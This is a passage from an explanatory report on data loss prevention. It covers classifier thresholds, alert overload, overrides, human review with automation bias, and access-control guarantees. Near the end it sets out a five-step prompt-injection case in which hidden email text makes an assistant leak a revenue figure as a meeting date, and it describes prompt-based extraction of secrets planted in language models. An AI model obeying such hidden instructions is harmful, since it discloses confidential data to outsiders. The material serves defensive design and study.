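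The rule also assumes that the classifier's score is a well-calibrated probability, meaning that 4 in 10,000 of the items scored 0.04% are sensitive. Many scores are not calibrated this way. A classifier trained on equal numbers of sensitive and harmless examples scores items as if the two were equally common. If it is otherwise accurate, an item that it scores at 50% has only a 0.1% chance of being sensitive in the company's mail, and the 0.04% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 29%. The company can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem, but checking the correction takes a lot of labeling. Someone would have to label about 50,000 items with a true probability of 0.04% to find just 20 sensitive ones.

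Some products don't offer fine enough settings anyway. Weaver, Shen and Johnson, in *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*, describe a DLP service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets customers choose a low, medium or high confidence threshold. Google's service has five levels. Instead of relying on probabilities, the firm can run its test set at each available setting, count the errors, scale them to its own base rate, and price each setting as in the table. This requires a believable value for *L* but not a calibrated score.

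None of these prices cover an insider who keeps rewriting a file until it gets through.

### More alarms than reviewers

A firm can choose a threshold based on cost and then find that it doesn't have enough reviewers to handle the alarms. Ten reviewers who each handle 12 alarms an hour for seven hours get through 840 a day. The classifier produces 5,579, so 4,739 are left over each day. If the firm keeps holding those messages, its staff will soon stop using email for anything urgent. If it releases them, and reviewers have been picking alarms at random, they will have stopped about 148 of the 984 sensitive items that the classifier caught. The other 836 go out along with the 16 that it missed. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, the effective miss rate is 85%, compared with 1.6% for the classifier in testing.

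Reviewing the most suspicious alarms first would do better. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on alerts from intrusion detection tools. Analysts work down a ranked list until their time runs out, rather than using a fixed threshold, which usually produces too many alerts or too few. The ranking combines five simple signs of risk, such as several different kinds of alert from one computer in a short time, or an alert of a type that seldom occurs. Across eight datasets, a true alert outranked a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when the ranking used only the severity level that each rule's author had assigned.

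This is a substantial improvement for a method that needs no training data. But only one of the eight datasets came from an enterprise network, with the rest from test environments, and Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes equally long to review. Ranking is also a less complete solution for DLP, because an unread block leaves somebody's email undelivered, while an unread intrusion alert does not interrupt the business. The firm still has to decide what happens to everything ranked below the point where reviewers stop.

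Overload of this kind is normal in security work. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115 million network alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The team's nine members received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. Software handled some alerts automatically from 2020, but nine people can't have read most of the rest one by one. Even with this many alerts, the network monitoring could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

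The effect of false alarms on operators is less certain. Axelsson believed that operators would learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, and suggested that most would lose faith in one that was wrong half the time. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment with intrusion detection. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security teams. The title comes from one analyst's remark about the team's alarms. On further questioning, most alarms described as false positives turned out to be "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation, as with the payroll email. The paper also cites a 2019 interview study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Benign triggers may explain the disagreement,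 since some analysts count them as false positives and others don't.

These are small samples of volunteers, and none of them were reviewing DLP alarms. The best-known case in the paper is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool raised a high-risk alarm about the malware, and the company's security team ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning it off is not unusual, because teams that distrust their alarms don't want software acting on them.

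### Overrides

The company could shorten the review queue by letting senders overrule the classifier themselves, which would take much less staff time. If a sender takes 15 seconds to read a warning and click past it, the 4,595 false blocks take about 19 hours a day across the company. Senders also have information that the classifier lacks, such as who the accountant is.

The best measurement of how people use the power to bypass a warning comes from a related problem, keeping passwords and access keys out of shared code. In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied a tool that does this at an American software company. A developer who gets a warning can remove the secret, abandon the change or bypass the warning. Over a year, developers bypassed 51.4% of roughly 142,000 warnings.

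The researchers then asked developers why they had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 answered. Half said the warning was false or concerned something already in the code. But 36% said the secret was real, including 14% who had since removed it, 8% who intended to, and 14% who meant to leave it. The developers' reasons included deadlines, secrets that protected nothing important, and the risk of breaking another team's software.

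These figures give a rough lower limit on the share of real secrets that got through. If 36% of the bypasses exposed a real secret, then about 19% of all warnings were correct but bypassed. Even if every warning that developers obeyed was also correct, they bypassed about 28% of the real secrets the tool had caught. The estimate relies on self-reports, and only a quarter of those asked replied. If senders in the mail example bypassed correct blocks at the same rate, the number of sensitive items leaving each day would rise from 16 to about 290.

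Overrides are spread unevenly among staff. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 20% of the developers who received warnings accounted for 85% of the exposed potential secrets, so a firm could start with a few teams and find out what is wrong there. The company also ran a second scan that tracked every bypassed secret. That is a good precaution for code, where the company can cancel an exposed password, but it is less useful for an email that has already reached a stranger.

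Clinicians have had the same experience for longer. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. An override rate does not show how many alerts were wrong, since a tired doctor may dismiss a valid one.

### Channels nobody monitors

Staff who find the official route too troublesome can also send items another way. If employees move 50 of the 1,000 daily sensitive items to personal phones, about 65 leave the company instead of 16. The company's own figures would improve, because the classifier would check fewer sensitive items and so miss fewer. Lowering the threshold enough to halve the miss rate stops eight more leaks a day, but it does more harm than good if the extra false blocks push more than about eight sensitive items a day onto uninspected channels.

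Plenty of evidence shows that people use such channels, at least for AI tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey by the login software company Okta, 52% of employees said they used AI tools without approval, and 39% of those employees shared confidential company documents with the tools.

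It is much less clear that false blocks drive employees to unapproved AI tools. None of these surveys compared firms with strict and lenient DLP. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports on a survey that suggests a simpler cause. About half of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Of those who used unapproved tools, 57% said their managers knew and supported it. If employees turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones fall short, a better approved tool may prevent more leaks than a better classifier would.

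In Cyberhaven's survey of 300 security managers, *The DLP Disconnect* (2025), 63% said that over-zealous DLP hindered employees in their jobs and 60% said that employees were always trying to bypass it. Cyberhaven uses the results to argue for replacing older products with its own, and "always trying" is a manager's impression rather than a count. Blocking plausibly leads employees to look for workarounds, but a firm that wants to know how often should compare traffic to webmail and AI sites before and after it starts blocking.

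### How protection falls below the tested level

The DLP team gets complaints about false blocks every day but usually gets none about missed leaks, because nobody notices them. The team is therefore under constant pressure to block less, and it has three easy ways to do so.

The first is to add exceptions. Cisco's *Reduce DLP False Positives with Data Matching Exclusions* explains how an administrator can list terms or patterns that should not trigger a violation, such as internal account numbers that look like Social Security numbers. If the same identifier is both included and excluded, the exclusion takes priority. Even a sensible exception will also exempt some real Social Security numbers if its pattern is a little too broad.

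Exceptions also tend to stay. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Of the exclusions that named a file or folder, an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% by choosing the right filename. These are not DLP rules, and an old exclusion isn't necessarily a bad one. But the reason Dhananjeyan and U give for the buildup would apply equally to DLP, since someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears but no one is responsible for removing it later. A DLP exception for any document marked "sample data"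 would be as easy to exploit as an exclusion based on a filename.

Some products make a similar adjustment automatically. Each time an administrator reports a false positive, Cloudflare's service assigns lower confidence to later matches in similar contexts. Weaver and colleagues say that this significantly reduces false positives over time, but they give no figures for misses. A mistaken report would make the software more likely to let through real sensitive data of the same kind. The adjustments also gradually make the classifier different from the one the firm tested.

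Raising the threshold is quicker. In the bell-curve example, cutting false blocks by 90% raised misses from 16 a day to 76. That is the right decision only if a leak costs less than about $1,400 on average. A team responding to complaints may raise the threshold without ever doing this calculation.

The third option is to stop blocking and only monitor, either for the whole company or for the departments that complain most. All 1,000 sensitive items then leave, although the logs may help an investigator later, as they did in the Ding case. In Cyberhaven's survey, 34% of respondents said they had disabled DLP for human resources and 32% for finance, the departments most likely to send a payroll spreadsheet. And 44% had stopped inspecting archive files, which are a common way to get around a filter.

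These concessions add up. Suppose exceptions exempt 5% of sensitive items, and the firm has stopped blocking in two departments that send 20% of those items. The share that gets out is 0.20 + 0.80 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.016), or about 25%. The classifier would still miss only 1.6% if the firm repeated the original test. To measure the actual leak rate, the firm has to run its test items through the live system with every exception and departmental setting in place.

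## Adding human review to the classifier's recommendation

A firm can have the classifier recommend a decision and a person make the final one. Suppose the classifier misses 1.6% of sensitive items, and a reviewer working without it would miss 10%. If the firm releases an item only when both clear it, and their errors are independent, 0.16% of sensitive items get out. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation to release, 1.6% get out.

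The lower figure also holds only if the reviewer reads every item, which is impossible at a million items a day. The benefit of human review therefore depends on which items reach the reviewer and how much the recommendation influences the reviewer's judgement.

### Sending uncertain items to a reviewer

Letting the software decide the items it classifies with high confidence can save reviewers' time. NATO's communications agency explored this in 2017 for its Information Clearing House, a checkpoint where staff review documents that pass between secure networks. In *Devil in the details*, Richter and Wrona trained classifiers on a public collection of about 30,000 declassified NATO documents that still had their original markings of confidential, secret or top secret. None was unclassified, so the study tested whether software could distinguish levels of secrecy but not whether it could separate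 sensitive documents from harmless ones.

The best classifier labelled close to 80% of the test documents correctly, compared with a third for guessing. Richter and Wrona tried many settings on the test set, which may have inflated the result a little. They scored over-classification and under-classification separately because marking a document too high is mostly an inconvenience, while marking it too low could cause a leak. They counted an error of two levels double, a weighting they called arbitrary.

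They proposed that staff concentrate on documents with low-confidence labels and check the rest only as far as audit and security required. They also sketched a confidence threshold above which they could be 99% sure that at least 95% of labels were correct, but did not build it. They judged the classifiers good enough to assist people but not to run alone. Newer models do better on similar material, as the results on diplomatic cables show. But even with that threshold, one in twenty confident labels could have been wrong, on documents that staff would check less closely.

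In the Canadian defence study *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, Brown and Charlebois (2010) tested software on declassified documents about Afghanistan, China or the Philippines, and let it label a document "unknown" when its confidence was low. When they combined two classifiers, they had to set aside between 23% and 36% of the documents to reduce the error rate on the rest to 10%.

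The mail example shows how much work this kind of routing can create. In the bell-curve model, moving from the tested threshold to the lower one caught 11 of the 16 daily misses and added about 10,000 false blocks. If the company sends those extra items to reviewers instead of blocking them, the reviewers have to find 11 sensitive items among roughly 10,000. The other 5 misses score too low to reach a reviewer.

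The bell curves also overstate how well this workflow catches misses, because they put most misses near the threshold, where a reviewer would see them. A model can be wrong with high confidence when it lacks the context that makes a message sensitive, as with the message about Kestrel's timetable. The confidence score comes from the same model as the decision, so it doesn't reveal the error. An insider who disguises a customer list well enough to get a very low score avoids both the block and the review.

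Unfamiliar topics are a likely source of confident errors. When Brown and Charlebois trained their classifiers on two of three topics and tested them on the third, the results were often hardly better than guessing. They suggested identifying a document's topic first, which their software could do with 98.7% accuracy. A firm could adapt this idea by sending reviewers any message unlike the training data, however confident the classifier is. This should catch some messages about new projects, though recognising an unfamiliar topic is harder than choosing among three known ones.

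The US State Department uses confidence-based routing to decide which old diplomatic cables to declassify. Growing volumes had made manual review unsustainable, so the department trained a model on reviewers' past decisions, according to its *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024). The model sorts cables into high-confidence declassifications, high-confidence decisions to keep cables classified, and cases that need a person. In a pilot on more than 78,000 cables, its decisions matched human reviewers' about 96% of the time, and it cut the number needing manual review by up to 63% (GovExec, 2023). People also check a random subset of the high-confidence decisions.

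In those checks, reviewers agreed with the model on 99.9% of 1,587 cables it had confidently declassified, according to State Department slides on the National Academies website. That figure measures agreement among the cables the model released, not the share of sensitive cables it missed. As with the released mail in the earlier example, it can be very high simply because few items are sensitive. If the reviewers knew the model's decisions, they may also have agreed with some of them out of deference.

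Reviewers agreed with the model less often on cables it had marked to stay secret, at 86.9% in one check and 58.1% in another. The department traced the second figure to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, and resolved the problem by going over the policy with them again. A disagreement between a person and a classifier therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### When the recommendation is wrong

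Showing a reviewer a missed item helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the classifier. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, tested this with 14 expert reviewers who compare documents with a classification guide (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*). They gave the reviewers 24 one-paragraph excerpts about a weapon system, 16 of which were classified. Half of the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

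Correct suggestions made the reviewers better at telling classified text from unclassified text, and wrong ones made them worse. Wrong suggestions did the most harm when a machine-learning tool labeled classified text "unclassified" and displayed the terms behind its suggestion. Reviewers then found 25% fewer classified excerpts than they did with no suggestion. Sandia withheld the actual rates for security reasons, but if the reviewers had found 80% of classified excerpts unaided, they would have found 60% with the wrong advice. The experimenters kept the highlighting used for correct suggestions, so the terms that showed the text was classified were presumably marked on the screen when reviewers cleared it.

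When a rule-based tool made the same wrong suggestion without an explanation, detection did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers complied more readily when the tool gave them more information. That is plausible, but the two tools differed in other ways, and the design implies that each reviewer saw only about two excerpts of each kind. The 25% drop would also not be statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing six conditions with the baseline. The result is a good reason to test explanations before using them, but it can't reliably predict how many leaks they will cause.

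In the second experiment, which was closer to real work, seven reviewers read whole documents, some more than 100 pages long, with a rule-based tool and an interactive classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time to reach a correct decision by 42%. The tool's correct and incorrect suggestions were for different documents, so some of that benefit may come from easier documents.

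Wrong suggestions did not clearly lower accuracy this time. Accuracy was 14% above the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% below it to 113% above. Stites and colleagues did not run significance tests because the sample was too small. They suggest that the interactive guide may have helped reviewers notice the tool's errors, but the interval also allows for a much larger drop than the one in the first experiment.

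Reviewers in the second experiment were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they rejected one. If that holds in larger samples, a firm can't rely on reviewers to ask for a second opinion on the cases where they most need it.

Both experiments differ from ordinary work. The reviewers did not know the tools and could not consult colleagues, which may have made them easier to mislead. But a third of the suggestions in the first experiment were wrong, and a good classifier errs much less often. Stites and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to miss rare events, so a better classifier's remaining errors could be harder for a reviewer to catch.

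Over-reliance on automated advice, or automation bias, varies a lot between studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real jobs. A firm's trained reviewers may therefore be less prone to it.

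Wrong recommendations can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

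People also ignore good advice. In an aircraft-recognition experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and US military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem that the software has failed to flag. A missed leak is usually this kind of error, because the reviewer sees a message with no warning on it.

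Recent research on language-model advice comes mostly from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions for doctors, cites 2026 reviews in which clinicians helped by a language model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied, and the reviews warned of publication bias. The paper also cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. A DLP reviewer would probably also do better with a good language model's advice on most messages and worse when the advice is wrong, but the size of both effects would need to be measured in DLP review.

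### Whether reviewers improve on the classifier

The Sandia experiments compared reviewers who had suggestions with reviewers who had none. A firm that already has a classifier also needs to know whether a reviewer does better than the classifier alone. Research on government archives gives a partial answer, because archivists have to remove sensitive material before opening records to the public.

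In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis recruited eight people with a background in politics or international relations and trained them to identify sensitive documents. Each reviewed 60 real UK government documents in three batches of 20, each containing 5 sensitive documents. One batch came with no predictions, one with predictions from a simulated classifier of medium accuracy, and one with perfect predictions.

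| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents the classifier found | Sensitive documents reviewers found | Harmless documents reviewers cleared | Reading speed, words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5% | 68% | 151 |
| Medium accuracy | 60% | 57.5% | 80% | 260 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 77% | 244 |

The classifier's predictions seem to have helped the reviewers a great deal. Without them, the reviewers did no better than chance when sensitive and harmless documents counted equally. With the medium classifier, they found far more of the sensitive documents and worked 72% faster. Each batch contained different documents, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gain.

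But giving these reviewers the final decision would have added almost nothing to the medium classifier and made the perfect one less effective. The medium classifier alone would have found 60% of the sensitive documents and cleared 80% of the harmless ones, almost exactly what the reviewers achieved with its help. When the classifier's predictions were perfect, the reviewers still overruled it on 15% of the sensitive documents.

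Experienced reviewers would probably do better, and some of these errors may be honest disagreements, because a single expert set the correct answer for each document and experts often disagree about sensitivity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, 2019) reports agreement scores of 0.55 for 150 documents judged by two experts and 0.44 for 50 judged by four. A classifier trained on such decisions will learn some of the inconsistency.

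McDonald also tested whether seeing the classifier's confidence helps reviewers. In the 2019 thesis, reviewers agreed with the classifier significantly more when its displayed confidence was high. The 2020 paper corrected for multiple comparisons and found no significant difference in agreement between any two confidence levels. The confidence scores were simulated and largely random, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an accurate score would help.

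### What each workflow can catch

A firm can put its reviewers at several points in the process, and each choice leaves some errors out of their sight.

| Workflow | False blocks | Misses near the threshold | Confident misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review blocked items only | Can catch | Cannot catch | Cannot catch |
| Review uncertain items | Can catch those near the threshold | Can catch | Cannot catch |
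| Review a random share of releases | Cannot catch | Can catch those in the sample | Can catch those in the sample |
| Judge every item before seeing the recommendation | Can catch | Can catch | Can catch |

Reviewing blocked items spares senders a lot of trouble, and people have their clearest advantage over software here because a reviewer can phone the payroll clerk or check the accountant's contract. But reviewers who see only blocked items cannot reduce misses, and they can add to them. If reviewers in the mail example wrongly release 5% of the 984 sensitive items blocked each day, the number that get out rises from 16 to 65. At the 15% rate from McDonald and colleagues' batch with perfect predictions, it rises to about 164.

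The order in which reviewers read held messages also matters, because holding messages delays legitimate work. McDonald's thesis simulated reviewers who lacked the time to read everything. When 10% of the documents were sensitive and the classifier was perfect, reviewers who started with the documents expected to take the least time to review released 18 documents an hour, compared with about 10 in random order. A DLP team could use the same approach to clear harmless messages quickly while the doubtful ones stay on hold.

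Reviewing a random share of releases is the only affordable workflow in the table that can expose sensitive messages the classifier confidently released in a large mail flow. It is mainly useful for measuring these misses, because in the mail example, reviewing a 1% sample would mean checking almost 10,000 messages a day to find about one miss a week at best. That message will already have reached its recipient unless the firm holds sampled messages during the review.

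The last workflow is meant to keep the recommendation from influencing the reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the recommendation reduced over-reliance. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the explanation for a block points to a Social Security number, a DLP reviewer can check it in seconds. An explanation for a release is much harder to check, because the reviewer would have to read the whole document to confirm that it contains nothing sensitive.

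Having reviewers decide before they see the classifier's recommendation does not help much if they can then change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important 25% cut-off. The switch corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this counts all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for any team with a long queue.

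A firm can avoid much of this by recording the reviewer's first decision and holding the item if either the reviewer or the classifier flags it as sensitive. A second reviewer then settles any disagreement. This comes closer to the independent checks behind the 0.16% figure, although a reviewer who has never heard of Kestrel will miss the same message as the classifier. It also produces more holds, since the reviewer's false alarms add to the classifier's.

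The firm can also run the software after people have finished their review. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) suggests training a classifier on reviewers' completed decisions and using it to find inconsistent ones. For example, if a reviewer has cleared one design document and held back a near-copy, the software could send both back for another look before the firm releases anything. It would be less likely to flag an error that reviewers make consistently, because it learns from their decisions.

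Having a person read every item is practical only on small channels. If an engineering firm sends 200 files a day to a contractor, and each takes five minutes to review, the firm needs about 17 hours of reviewers' time a day. That much work may be justified for design documents worth $1 million each, though long technical files would take much longer.

Even on such a channel, the reviewer can misjudge content. An insider can write a plausible cover note, claim that a client is waiting, or hide data in a file that looks ordinary on the screen. The messages that Ball and colleagues constructed to look innocent to a filter might look innocent to a human reader too. A careful reviewer may still stop a clumsy attempt or ask the sender a difficult question.

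## Choosing controls that can carry a guarantee

A reviewer and a classifier both have to judge content correctly, and a determined sender can shape the content to mislead them. A firm that wants a guarantee against such a sender needs at least one control that doesn't depend on judging the content correctly.

### What a guarantee rests on

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the standard account of such a control for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the hard problem was a malicious user with a legitimate account. The proposed solution was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data or a program against a list of what each user may do. An outside authority writes the list, so the monitor never has to judge whether a request is a good idea. Anderson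 set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three requirements for a reference monitor. Testers had broken into it several times, which convinced Anderson that it couldn't protect itself from tampering. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while it ran most of its own code on the user's behalf. The operating system as a whole couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to check completely.

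The payroll server's approved list of addresses, from the earlier example of a security guarantee, could meet all three requirements. The rule is exact, because an address either is on the list or isn't. The firewall has to block every other connection out of the server, and neither the clerk nor any malware on the clerk's laptop can have permission to edit the list. The check is a comparison whose code a programmer can read in an afternoon. It can still fail if the software overlooks hidden (Bcc) recipients, or if an approved address is a mailing list whose members somebody else controls.

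A classifier can run inside a gateway that is tamper-proof and always invoked, but an analyst still can't prove that the classifier's verdicts are right in every case. Nobody can write down exactly which documents are sensitive, so the analyst has nothing to check the verdicts against.

The US standards agency NIST still lists the reference monitor in its catalogue of security controls, in almost the same words, but csf.tools' *AC-25* shows that none of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it, not even the set for high-impact systems. Few firms will have bought software verified this thoroughly. Anderson also acknowledged that the idea depends on the system identifying each user correctly, on the hardware working, and on other measures protecting the building and the communication lines.

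### Proving that nothing leaks

Anderson was sceptical of testing security by attack. If a team of attackers fails to get in, "the security state of the system is unknown", because a better team might have succeeded. Failing to find a leak therefore proves much less than finding one.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) makes this difference precise for language models that hold secrets. Anyone given a prompt that extracts the secret can confirm the leak by running it. Certifying that no permitted prompt extracts the secret is, in general, co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and Feng and Stiller also identify restricted kinds of model that software can certify quickly.

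To measure what a partial search misses, researchers trained models to memorise invented secrets and refuse to reveal them. They tested 48 combinations of model and secret on all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set, and thirty combinations leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried a random 256 of the prompts would, on average, find no leak in 41% of those thirty. Many of the misses came from combinations where only a few prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to try 3,892 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

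A clean result on 256 prompts supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. That is about 1.1%, close to what the rule of three gives, but an attacker needs only one prompt that leaks. Even a check of every prompt applies only to the conditions in which it ran. When Feng and Stiller processed the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 verdicts changed.

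These were models with planted secrets, not DLP classifiers, but the problem is worse for a mail gateway because nobody can list all possible emails. A rule that ignores content avoids this problem. If the payroll server has three approved addresses, an auditor checks three entries and the code that enforces them, and the result holds for every message anyone could write.

Some rules about content can also carry a guarantee, if the guarantee is narrow enough. Feng and Stiller point out that when an exact test flags an output, a trusted filter can replace it with a safe one. A payroll filter could guarantee that no message leaves with any of the firm's 300 Social Security numbers written as nine consecutive digits, as long as it holds every message it can't read in full. The guarantee wouldn't cover a number written out in words.

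### One spreadsheet under three rules

The payroll spreadsheet can illustrate the three kinds of fixed rule that firms use most.

An access list names who may open the file, such as the clerk, the payroll manager and the head of human resources. A destination allow-list names the addresses to which the payroll server may send anything, here only the accountant's. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings* says that information flow controls regulate where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information".

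An information-flow label is a tag, such as "Payroll", that stays with the data. Software copies the tag to anything made from that data, and a rule determines who may receive items with that tag. For example, an accountant may receive items tagged "Payroll" but not items tagged "Design".

| Event | Access list | Destination allow-list | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer tries to open the file | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
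| The clerk picks a wrong address on the payroll server | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| The clerk saves the file to a laptop and misaddresses it there | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the laptop's mail software checks labels |
| The clerk pastes 30 rows into a new message on the laptop | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the label survives pasting |
| The clerk sends the accountant a design document by mistake | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the document has the right label |
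| The clerk photographs the screen | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Labels cover the most events, but they depend the most on other software, because every program that copies, converts or summarises the file has to pass the label on. Microsoft has been adding this to Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. According to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026), since July 2026 files that Copilot generates have taken the highest label among their sources. In a demonstration with invented data, Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a "Highly Confidential" conversation into a report, and the report received the same label. The label didn't depend on classifying the report's text, so paraphrasing could not have changed it.

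The coverage still has gaps. Copilot can turn documents into an audio summary. In October 2026, Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reported that the recording would inherit the strictest label if the user saved it to Microsoft's cloud storage, but would have no label if it stayed in the notebook where Copilot made it. A label also needs a rule to enforce it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even when no rule that applies to Copilot checks for that label.

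Taking the highest label can also lose information about who may read each source. Suppose a memo draws on the payroll file, which only the head of human resources and the clerk may read, and on a merger plan, which only the head of human resources and the finance director may read. If both sources are labeled only "Highly Confidential", the memo will be too, and the finance director may be able to open it and read the salaries. A safer rule would open the memo only to people who may read every source, in this case the head of human resources.

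### The case for access control

That rule is the core of *Position*, a September 2025 paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft. The researchers argue that filters on an AI system's inputs and outputs are probabilistic, and that only deterministic access control can reliably prevent disclosure to people without permission. They call filters useful but insufficient, because none comes with a guarantee for the whole system.

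Their main example is an AI assistant that searches a user's mailbox for relevant material before it drafts an email. The attack takes five steps:

1. Bob, an outsider, emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month.
2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches her mailbox and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
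4. It drafts a reply that proposes 7 May.
5. Alice sees nothing wrong with the date and sends it.

An input filter might catch the hidden text, but it will sometimes fail, partly because Alice's manager could make the same request for the revenue. An output filter has only an ordinary date to inspect. Bhatt and colleagues add that DLP software can't tell whether an answer draws on documents that its recipient may not read. A day of the month carries only about five bits, so this disguise works better for a single figure than for a customer list, but a single figure can be worth a lot before an earnings announcement.

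Under their rule, everyone who will receive an output must have permission to read all the content used to produce it. The assistant would check Bob's permissions as well as Alice's before giving the revenue figure to the model. Bob has no access, so the figure never reaches the model, and the hidden text can't extract it, however it is worded. If the reply also goes to Charlie, the assistant checks Charlie's permissions too. The one exception is that when Alice reviews drafts herself, the assistant may ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Bob can't read.

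The same rule applies to fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a firm's own documents. A model can repeat or paraphrase what it learned, so Bhatt and colleagues would let a person use it only if that person is allowed to read every training document. If all 500 employees of a firm can read 1,000 documents and only 20 of them can read another 200, the firm can train on the 1,000 and let everyone use the model, or train on all 1,200 and restrict it to those 20 people. A large firm that trained on everything could end up with a model nobody is allowed to use, because no one has access to every document.

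Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a graph problem. They draw a line from each document to each person who may read it, then look for a set of documents and a set of people in which every person has a line to every document. The option with 500 people has 500,000 lines and the option with 20 has 24,000, so a search for the most lines would choose the first. Finding the best option is NP-complete, and Microsoft uses a shortcut in Copilot Tuning, a product that trains models on customers' data. The shortcut may produce a less useful model, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because any fully connected pair of sets satisfies the rule.

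The argument against treating filters as guarantees is convincing and agrees with what Ball and colleagues proved about filters in general. The claim that access control can "reliably" prevent disclosure depends on four things that often go wrong in practice.

### Where exact rules fall short

The lists can be wrong. If someone has shared the payroll folder with the whole company, the assistant will apply the list correctly and let every employee see the salaries. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the detection of wrong permissions to other tools. The Norwegian work on data guards found that labels can be wrong too. Many firms also let a classifier apply the labels, so a rule that relies on labels will fail on items the classifier misses. In December 2026, Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) described a planned control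 that would keep unlabeled sensitive items out of answers from Cowork, another of Microsoft's AI tools, but only if something has already classified those items as sensitive.

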